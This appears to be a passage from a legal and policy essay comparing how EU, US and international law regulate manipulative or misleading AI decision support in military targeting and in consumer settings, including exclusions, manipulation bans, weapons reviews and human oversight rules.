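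The first reason is sound, but it does not explain why the exclusion is so wide. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telecoms data, the EU's highest court held that the national security exception covers only what governments do by themselves. If a state acts through private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law still applies. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the AI Act, which also excludes private contractors, arguably conflicts with this case law. But the court was stopping states from escaping EU laws that already applied to them. It did not require legislators to make every law as broad as they could. The ruling therefore supports the claim that the EU could have written a narrower exclusion more strongly than the claim that the exclusion is unlawful.

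The EU also does more in defence than the treaty argument implies. It funds military AI through the European Defence Fund, including €18 million for FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and €13.5 million for EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Besliu reports that no EU institution has authority to track such systems after the projects end, and a Commission spokesperson told her that the fund supports only research and development. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, observes that the EU found ways around its limited defence powers after Russia invaded Ukraine, and argues that it should now write a framework for defence AI. The EU could presumably also set conditions on the projects it funds.

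The argument from legislative powers applies only to the EU. The US Congress and the British Parliament can legislate on both military and civilian matters, so a country outside the EU that regulates the two separately needs a different justification.

The law of armed conflict protects people near a target, and a commander can face trial for breaking it. But Recital 24 of the EU AI Act cites international law only to justify excluding military and defence uses from the Act. To justify excluding national security uses, it cites the member states' responsibility for national security, "the specific nature and operational needs" of the work, and national rules. A person whom a domestic intelligence agency's software wrongly flags as a threat is not in an armed conflict, so the law of armed conflict does not protect them.

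### How much international law there is on military AI

International law's long-standing rules on attacking civilians apply whether or not AI is used, but nearly everything states have added about AI itself is voluntary.

The United Nations, like the EU, handles military and civilian AI separately. The General Assembly passed several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI before it took up military AI in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. It addresses military AI in a separate series of resolutions. It adopted the second, 80/58, in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. Russia and the United States had opposed that resolution in committee, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia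 Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

Resolution 80/58 called for three days of informal talks in Geneva and a written summary, according to UNODA. The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States stayed away. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful, but they reached no consensus on any of the proposals, and Russia's representative firmly opposed binding measures.

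On 30 October 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a third resolution, with 171 states in favour. It provides for further talks, in the form of a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). An analysis in GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the Geneva meeting could lead to a single permanent forum for military AI, though the great powers' reluctance will probably make that difficult.

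Leaving military uses out of a resolution on AI evidently does not guarantee agreement on the rest. In late November 2026, another UN committee approved a draft resolution on governing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that Russia had sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and had excluded military uses from it. The vote does not show that states agree more about military AI, because the dispute was partly about the UN's role in AI and probably about the sponsors, while the military resolution asks states for little beyond discussion.

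Governments have also met outside the UN, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 participating countries endorsed a non-binding list of 20 principles, while the United States and China declined, according to Particle News' *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit*. (Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the number of participants at 80.) More states joined later, and an undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine. The list does not include the United States, China, Russia or Israel, so the armies that use Maven and Lavender are not committed to the principles, even voluntarily.

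In REAIM (2026), the endorsing states recognise that AI can help protect civilians and support better-informed decisions when armies apply it appropriately, but that it can also create risks. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research is writing voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). All five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, have helped to pay for the institute's new centre on AI, which suggests they object more to binding rules than to discussion.

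Only one current negotiation might produce something stronger. On 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, well short of the binding ban many of them wanted, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Even a strict instrument might do little about AI that influences people's decisions, because it would cover weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding.

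The legislators' second reason is thus stronger for the conduct of an attack than for the software behind it. International law has many rules on whether a commander may strike a building, but almost no specific ones on how well a ranking system must perform before a commander may rely on it. The AI Act imposes that sort of requirement on the border police.

### The Council of Europe and the United States

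The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, has a convention on AI that treats defence and national security differently from each other. According to its *Explanatory Report* (2024), national defence is outside the convention because it is outside the organisation's founding statute. For national security, a state "is not required" to apply the convention but may choose to. The convention covers ordinary police work, including work on threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. It also covers the civilian uses of dual-use systems.

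The report also sets conditions for national security work that it does not set for defence. Security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, and must also be necessary and proportionate where the relevant treaties require it. States already had these duties under treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI convention adds no protection here. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticises the provision as a "blanket exemption", which is a fair description as far as the convention's own safeguards are concerned.

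The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records that the EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026 and declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act. Because the Act has its own exclusions, a contractor working solely for an EU country's security service can be outside both the Act and the convention.

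The United States has no general AI law from which to exclude the military, and its main dividing line is in the government's rules for its own use of AI. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a "national security system". Under federal law, that term includes systems involved in intelligence, the command of military forces, or weapons, but generally not routine business software for tasks such as payroll.

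In the United States, the division therefore depends on what a system does, not on which department owns it. An AI tool that helps the Pentagon with routine personnel management could come under the civilian rules, while Maven almost certainly does not. In the worked example, the memorandum would not apply to the retailer, since it binds only federal agencies. It would cover the border police, unless their software counted as part of a national security system, but not the army's targeting version. The arrangement is also less durable than a statute, since the White House can rewrite a memorandum without Congress.

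### Domestic security and armed conflict

Article 2(3) of the AI Act puts military and national security uses of AI under one exclusion, though they are quite different activities. An army at war may lawfully kill people, and usually acts against foreigners abroad. A security service at home mostly watches and sorts people who live under its own country's laws and, in peacetime, can turn to courts, lawyers and elected representatives. The border police in the example resemble the security service much more than the army, but the exclusion still covers them if their government can describe their work as national security.

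That description is easy to apply too broadly. The EU's highest court treats a threat as one to national security, rather than public security, if it is serious enough and is present or foreseeable rather than general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company cannot apply this test when it designs and sells a system, because a specific threat may become a general one years later. Terrorism can count as either kind of threat. She warns that some governments may want to extend the exclusion to border management, and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as an example of governments invoking national security to avoid EU oversight.

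People harmed by this still have some legal protection. Data protection law applies when a security agency uses data that private companies or the police first collected, and the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), prepared for the Geneva talks, argues that human rights law also applies in wartime and covers the development of AI as well as its use. But these laws mostly let people challenge what a government has already done. They do not usually require anyone to test a ranking system before it is used to flag suspects, and requiring such tests is the AI Act's main contribution.

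The rules for armed conflict have different gaps. Long-standing law sets demanding rules for attacks, but there are few agreed standards for AI software and no outside regulator. CEPS warns that the exclusion leaves responsibility with member states or, at worst, with the defence industry alone.

There is a good argument for keeping the exclusion for AI used in war, although deleting it would be the natural remedy. The AI Act sets rules for whether a product is safe enough to sell. Regulators can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system, which makes sense for hiring software but could leave troops without a tool in the middle of a battle. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but lawful and unlawful strikes both kill, and it has no test for telling them apart. Armies also update software during wars, sometimes quickly, and waiting for a new conformity assessment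 after each major change could get soldiers killed. The CNAS commentary *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024) argues that the Act will affect military innovation even with the exclusion, because so much AI is dual-use.

Armies also have their own checks. Gambula told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. Military AI therefore has some rules, but they may not protect people near a target, because a buyer's standards mainly ensure that the buyer gets what it paid for. A system could meet every requirement in its contract and still misclassify too many schools as barracks if the contract set no limit on that error.

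The objection to using market law in war is convincing for lethal force and military operations, but not for a security service that ranks residents of its own country for surveillance. That work resembles what the Act already regulates when police do it. Secrecy is a difficulty there, but the Act already makes some allowance for it in policing. Legislators could therefore keep the military exclusion and narrow the one for national security, perhaps by applying the high-risk duties to domestic uses, with confidential registration and security-cleared inspectors. In the EU, the treaty could limit how far they narrow it.

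Governments could borrow the EU AI Act's methods for military uses without extending the Act itself. SIPRI (2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute, draws lessons from the Act for global talks on military AI, including focusing on specific risks and investing in an oversight body that works by gathering information. Such a body would need to know how often an army's software is wrong, but would not need the power to take the software away. Armies have not yet agreed on a common way to measure how often it is wrong.

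## What counts as wrongful influence

Establishing that an AI system influenced people wrongfully requires a legal standard, even if we can reliably count how often they follow its bad advice. Civilian and military law have very different standards. Civilian standards mostly protect the person making the decision, while the law of armed conflict mostly protects the people the decision may kill or injure.

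### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a few AI practices outright, and the first two prohibitions concern influence. They have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if it meets all of four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
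2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition alone describes AI influence, which may be good or bad. The other conditions make it wrongful. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty, if they also materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not require any particular technique.

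The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 explain its reading of the article but do not bind courts. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to weigh the arguments. A system can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, for example because it learned in training that a certain kind of pressure works. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Recital 29 of the Act adds that ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation if it complies with other laws.

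The harm condition probably excludes most everyday cases. The persuasive chatbot in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues arguably met the first three conditions, but an unwanted e-book is not a significant harm. A chatbot that used the same methods to sell expensive loans to people already in debt could well break both prohibitions.

### Platform rules and the chatbots they miss

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, sets a lower threshold, with no requirement of harm. It forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The ban does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, which removes much of its effect on selling.

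Two other articles deal with recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their rankings in their terms and conditions, and to make it easy to switch between rankings if they offer more than one. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling.

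These rules suit a feed, where a platform distributes content that other people made, but a chatbot writes its own answers for one user at a time. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) illustrates the difference with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over risks from Grok, including manipulated sexual images. The DSA allowed this because X is a very large platform and the images spread there. If a standalone chatbot had produced the same images in a private conversation, the Commission could not have acted under the DSA.

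ChatGPT may become a partial exception. OpenAI reported that 120.4 million people in the EU used its search feature each month, nearly three times the threshold for the strictest duties. As of spring 2026, the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Designation would bring independent audits, risk assessments and the duties in Article 38. But the ban in Article 25 applies to online platforms and does not mention search engines, so it would probably not cover a manipulative answer from ChatGPT even after designation.

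EU platform law is thus strictest about the weaker kind of influence. In the experiments on shopping and politics, open persuasion in conversation changed people's choices and opinions far more than reordering a list or a feed did.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Consumer law fills part of this gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU, whatever technology it uses, and prohibits misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls it a "general safety net". A shopping chatbot that hides its sponsor could break EU law even though the DSA does not cover it. But the directive applies only to commercial dealings, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that quietly argued for a political party.

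The United States has a similarly broad test in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice, including an omission, is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they choose. No proof of injury is required. A practice can be unfair without involving a falsehood, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Both tests can apply to the design of a website. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

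On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 10 would apply the DSA's language about deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business with an online interface, which would close much of the gap for chatbots that sell things. The proposal would also blacklist ten manipulative designs, let the Commission extend that list without new legislation, and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

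Some of the proposal's other provisions go beyond sales. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A companion chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking might therefore fall under the law even if it sold them nothing. The proposal would also require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves users to protect themselves. She writes that the Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models.

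The proposal sets levels of human control, a subject more familiar from debates about weapons. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a consumer using an AI shopping agent for the first time would have to choose whether to confirm every contract it proposes, only certain kinds, or none.

### The rules on attacks

The law of armed conflict has three main rules on attacks, and the fullest statement of them is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. (The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.)

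Distinction means that a force may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and that a building such as a school has no military use.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It does not forbid all civilian deaths, and it sets no numerical ratio.

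People who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

Courts judge these decisions by what the attacker knew or should have known at the time. After the Second World War, a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a stricter test, based on what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who made reasonable use of the available information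 would have expected.

Misleading software may therefore reduce a commander's guilt for a disastrous strike, if it gave the commander good reason to believe the target was lawful. The duty to verify limits this excuse, since a commander who approves every recommendation unread has not done everything feasible. But none of the three rules makes it wrong in itself to pressure or steer the commander, because an army works by orders and could hardly function if its officers were as free to choose as shoppers are.

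The rules are also weaker when AI increases the number of decisions. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, explains that commanders judge proportionality strike by strike. If software finds many more lawful targets, as Israeli systems reportedly did in Gaza, total civilian deaths can rise steeply without any single attack breaking the rule. US consumer law handles accumulated harm better, because a small loss to each of many people can count as a substantial injury.

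### One list in two settings

Suppose a ranked list shows the top option in bold, hides the system's uncertainty, and selects the top option by default, so that clicking "continue" accepts it.

In the civilian version, an online marketplace ranks used laptops and lists the top one with "8 hours of battery life", although the system estimates between three and nine hours. In the military version, a headquarters ranks buildings to strike and the top one is labeled "command post", although the system puts the probability of that at 60%.

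The most serious legal problem with the laptop list is that it hides uncertainty. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that hiding information can be a misleading omission under EU consumer law, although it is not always clear when. In the United States, the marketplace would need a reasonable basis for the eight-hour claim, which its own estimate undermines.

The bold type is harder to object to. Druces, another law firm, says the DSA addresses designs that visually favour one option. But the provision it cites only allows the Commission to issue guidelines on prominence, and consumer law would mostly apply here instead of the DSA. Every list has a top item, and highlighting it for an honest reason misleads nobody. If a seller had secretly paid for the position, the marketplace would be breaking EU consumer law.

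The default is also probably lawful if shoppers can easily change it. Dolejš reports that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would blacklist making people think that the highlighted option is their only one, but a visible list of alternatives avoids that. The AI Act's ban would not apply, because a disappointing battery is not a significant harm.

No targeting rule specifically prohibits any of these features, but the hidden uncertainty is again the most serious. An officer cannot give a building the benefit of the doubt without knowing that there is doubt. An army would struggle to argue that it did everything feasible to verify the target if its system had calculated a 40% chance of error and had not shown it to the officer. The bold type and the default would matter mainly if they led the officer to overlook a similar target with fewer civilians nearby.

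| Feature | List of laptops | List of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Top option in bold | Probably lawful, unless it hides a payment | No specific rule, but could conceal a less dangerous target |
| Uncertainty hidden | Probably misleading | Evidence of a failure to take precautions |
| Top option set as default | Probably lawful if easy to change | No specific rule, but relevant if nobody checked the target |

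The two bodies of law can still reach opposite results. If the building really was a command post and no civilians were nearby, nobody is likely to challenge the strike, however much the screen influenced the officer. An officer with full information and plenty of time who knowingly bombs a working school commits a war crime, even though nothing impaired the officer's judgment. By contrast, the laptop list could break consumer law even if the buyer loved the laptop, because the list was likely to mislead people.

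### Separate spheres

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that different social goods belong to different spheres, each with its own principles for distributing them. Injustice arises when success in one sphere brings control over another, as when the rich can buy political office. Morgan Plummer, a former US Army officer and defence official who now works on AI policy, applies this idea to AI in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone* (2025), which addresses how governments should use AI in rivalry short of war.

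Plummer argues that each instrument of national power has its own moral logic. Diplomats may persuade but should respect the other side's agency. Intelligence and information work depends on truth, accountability and people's freedom to think for themselves. The principles are necessity and proportionality in war, and fairness, consent and transparency in markets. He warns that AI is "too portable", because a capability acceptable in one sphere can be corrosive in another. Models used to target enemy destroyers, for example, should not also target voters, dissidents or markets.

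Separate standards have a principled basis because different principles govern war and commerce. Consent is central to consumer sales but irrelevant to military targeting, where necessity can justify killing. Necessity cannot justify misleading a shopper. A single standard would have to give up one set of principles or become vague enough to cover both. Legislators might also weaken a shared standard to accommodate war, and consumers would then lose protection.

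The argument has two difficulties. Walzer was writing about how societies distribute goods such as money and office, and saying that a tool belongs to a sphere is a further step. Plummer's spheres also overlap. A list of targets is a military product made from intelligence, so by his own account it should meet the standard of truth as well as the standards of necessity and proportionality. That would rule out hiding the 60%, for much the same reason that the marketplace should not hide its range of battery lives.

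Portability is also an awkward argument for separate institutions. If the main danger is that capabilities move between the military and civilian spheres, two regulators who each watch only their own side could miss the transfer. Plummer himself proposes a single framework, written by the US National Security Council's staff, that would sort the government's uses of AI into prohibited, restricted and permitted ones. His argument supports setting different rules for different uses much better than it supports having separate regulators.

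### A common core

Supporters of a common standard can reply that the basic wrong in both settings is impairing a person's ability to judge. Civilian laws already describe this wrong in similar words. The AI Act refers to impairing the ability to make an informed decision, and the DSA to "free and informed decisions". The targeting rules do not mention the ability to judge, but they depend on it, because they protect civilians by giving duties to the people who plan and approve attacks, and a person whom the software has misled cannot carry out those duties properly. The shopper's judgment matters for the shopper's own sake and the officer's for the sake of people near the target, but the software impairs the user's judgment in both cases.

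The AI Act's definition of manipulation seems to cover a misleading target list, because it counts harm to "another person". Only the military exclusion clearly keeps such a list outside the ban. A military version of the definition would have to refer to unlawful harm, because lawful strikes also cause significant harm. The law of armed conflict would determine which harm is unlawful.

Defining impairment precisely enough to enforce a rule against it is harder. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), EU law has no common definition even of "dark patterns", the usual name for manipulative designs. A Commission working paper quoted in A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* defines them as commercial design practices that "can influence consumers to take decisions they would not have taken otherwise". Taken literally, this definition would include a helpful recommendation.

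A tester could instead measure how well people tell good advice from bad by subtracting the share who follow wrong advice from the share who follow right advice. A design would impair judgment if it narrowed that gap compared with a plainer version of the same list. The table applies this measure to invented numbers for a task with two possible answers. People follow the AI if their final answer matches its answer.

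| Invented example | Plain list that shows uncertainty | Bold, preselected list that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI when it is right | 85% | 95% |
| Follow the AI when it is wrong | 35% | 75% |
| Gap | 50 points | 20 points |
| Wrong final decisions, if the AI is right 90% of the time | 17% | 12% |
| Wrong final decisions, if the AI is right 60% of the time | 23% | 33% |

The second list impairs judgment by this measure. But if the AI is accurate, people who use that list make fewer mistakes, because they rarely reject good advice. A rule against impairment would then ban the design that leads to fewer mistakes. Someone who thinks people have a right to make up their own minds might accept that for laptops, but it is much harder to accept if the extra mistakes kill people.

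The total number of errors can mislead too. Suppose the wrong advice is to strike a school. With the accurate AI, people using the plain list would follow it in 3.5% of all decisions (35% of the 10% in which the AI is wrong), and people using the second list in 7.5%. The second list would lead to fewer errors overall but more than twice as many strikes on schools. The same measure can therefore support opposite choices, depending on which errors matter most, and a common standard would not settle which errors those are.

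The measure also fails for choices with no correct answer, such as which novel to buy. A regulator could check whether shoppers understood who had paid for a recommendation, but it could not calculate their error rate.

Experience with consumer law suggests that a general standard would be hard to enforce anyway. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design, but that the practices spread because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. The proposed blacklist is meant to avoid this by naming particular designs. Several of them, such as false claims that stock is running low and repeated prompts to reverse a refusal, have no obvious military equivalent, so making consumer rules more precise would also make them less useful to an army.

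### A rule against concealment

One part of the common core does seem precise enough. A rule could forbid designers and deployers of an AI system from hiding or misstating information the system holds that users need to judge a recommendation. This would include how uncertain the recommendation is, what alternatives the system found and whether anyone paid to influence the ranking. An inspector could check compliance by comparing what the system calculated with what it displayed, without having to decide which laptop or target was best.

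The rule would need limits. No screen can show everything, and an officer with ten seconds to decide may be worse off with a page of caveats. Displaying a probability helps only if it is accurate, and some language models may not provide a reliable one. An army may also have to withhold the source of its intelligence, although it could still show that the source was weak. Each setting would need its own guidance on what information matters most and how to present it.

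The rule would also fail to cover some wrongs, which need separate rules. A chatbot can press a truthful argument so persistently that a tired person gives in, and an app can encourage compulsive use without hiding anything. The rule would not stop civilian deaths from rising because of a larger number of individually lawful strikes.

Sullivan warns that governance tools designed for civilian AI may fail in armies, where secrecy and competition weaken outside checks. But he also argues that, at least in high-stakes operations, the law of armed conflict should govern how developers design AI systems as well as the final decision to strike. If he is right, the duty to take precautions could include a rule against concealment, which would not depend on any claim about a commander's autonomy. Consumer law could have the same rule for reasons of fairness. The rule would forbid the marketplace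 from hiding the range behind its "8 hours" and the headquarters from hiding the 60% behind its "command post". Each setting's own law would govern the bold type and the default.

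## Testing and human review before and during use

Any rule on AI influence, including one against concealment, needs somebody to check systems against it. Armies and civilian regulators both rely on tests before a system enters use and on people who review its output afterwards. Military and civilian tests are used to answer different questions, but human reviewers tend to fail for the same reasons in both settings.

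### Weapons reviews and military tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually through military lawyers who work from technical test results. The state need not publish the outcome, and no international body checks it. The article does not bind the United States, which never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of new weapons.

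Lawyers developed these reviews for objects with fairly stable effects. A review can establish whether a missile is accurate enough to hit one building without hitting the one next to it, and that finding will probably hold for years. A ranking system's performance depends on its data, its users and its latest update. It could pass a review in spring and perform much worse by autumn because analysts had stopped refreshing a database.

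It is also disputed whether a decision-support system needs a review at all. On a narrow reading of Article 36, the Maven Smart System is not a weapon, because it damages nothing and an officer decides what to do with its output. If everything that informs a commander were a means of warfare, lawyers would have to review maps and weather forecasts too. On a broader reading, a review should cover both a missile and the software that proposes its targets, because together they determine who dies, and the software matters more for telling soldiers from civilians. The narrow reading would also let an army avoid a review by buying the software separately from the weapon.

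The broader reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, but it needs a limit. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, though for regulation in general and not as an interpretation of Article 36. They would apply stricter oversight to military systems that both depend on machine learning in a way that creates particular risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places, and contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human oversees them. Their examples include Maven and the Israeli system Lavender, while a paper map would not meet the criteria.

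Even under the broader reading, a legal review would not reveal how often officers follow a system's bad advice. Nearly any targeting tool has some lawful use, so lawyers would rarely ban one outright. They could attach conditions, such as forbidding its use on sites whose intelligence files nobody has updated for a year.

In military test and evaluation, engineers and troops try out a system in laboratories, on ranges and in exercises to see how well it works. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that certification procedures still reflect conventional weapons and leave it largely unclear how to measure AI. They are especially concerned about brittleness, a rapid drop in performance when conditions differ from those in the training data. In one of their examples, a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Repeated tuning can make this worse, because developers who keep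 adjusting a system until it passes trials in Europe may be fitting it to conditions there.

Maven's accuracy varied widely with conditions. It identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Maven has probably improved since then, and recognising a truck in an image is only one step towards recommending a target. But an average score would be a poor basis for approving such a system, since an enemy can choose to move in bad weather.

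### Conformity assessments and platform risk assessments

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as the border police's ranking software. The company checks its own system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that it complies. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, no outsider takes part. Independent assessors, known as notified bodies, are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems.

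The civilian check is therefore less independent than it sounds. As in an Article 36 review, those who want the system to pass decide whether it does. The main difference is that a civilian authority can later demand the company's documents, order corrections and impose fines, whereas nobody outside the state has comparable power over a weapons review.

Most of the high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were originally due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as border control and hiring, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For now, neither the border police nor an army has to buy ranking software that has passed these checks.

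The largest online platforms and search engines have a different duty under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, they must assess whether their services create or worsen systemic risks, including harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, for instance by testing and changing their ranking algorithms.

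| Check | What it is meant to establish | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Whether international law would prohibit the system's use | The state that acquires it |
| Military test and evaluation | Whether it works in the operations planned for it | The armed forces and their contractors |
| AI Act conformity assessment | Whether the product meets the Act's requirements | Usually the company that makes it |
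| DSA risk assessment | Whether the service harms groups of people or society | The platform |

A DSA assessment covers a feed's effects on large numbers of people rather than its accuracy, because a feed has no correct order. Platforms can measure these effects by showing different rankings to different users. An army can't compare two targeting systems by letting each choose half of its strikes, so it must rely on exercises, simulations and records of past operations.

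Some consumer systems fall outside all four checks. A shopping chatbot that steers people towards sponsored books is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, and if it runs in its own app, it is probably not a very large platform either. The underlying model may have been tested, but nobody is required to test the finished chatbot.

### Human judgment during use

The main US policy on human control of weapons is the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a department summary, the weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions.

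The Department of Defense directive mostly does not apply to decision support. Its scope clause covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this omission to a mistaken presumption that such software leaves human judgment intact.

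The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out potential targets to their operators and help prioritise them, which is much of what Maven does. The directive can therefore cover this function when it is part of a missile launcher but not when it runs on a computer at headquarters. Extending the directive to target recommendations would remove this inconsistency without requiring anyone to settle what counts as a means of warfare.

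Current US policy points towards faster deployment. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the update as pending and argues that it should tighten the directive's definitions. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, provisions in the Senate's annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents to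 Congress. Those testing rules concern fully autonomous weapons, so they would do little about Maven.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

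Nothing in that list is specific to civilian uses. An army could adopt it for targeting software almost word for word, and it would give testers more specific criteria than "appropriate levels" of judgment does. This part of oversight seems well suited to a common standard, though perhaps only because neither Article 14 nor the directive addresses the hardest question, which is how much time a reviewer must have for each decision and how many decisions one person may review in a day.

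Article 14 has one firmer rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely by face or another biometric feature. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so even this civilian law allows less review for the agencies most likely to have to act quickly.

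Article 14 does not help shoppers who use a chatbot, because in consumer settings the user is the only human reviewer. That user is usually untrained, so the safeguards have to be in the product.

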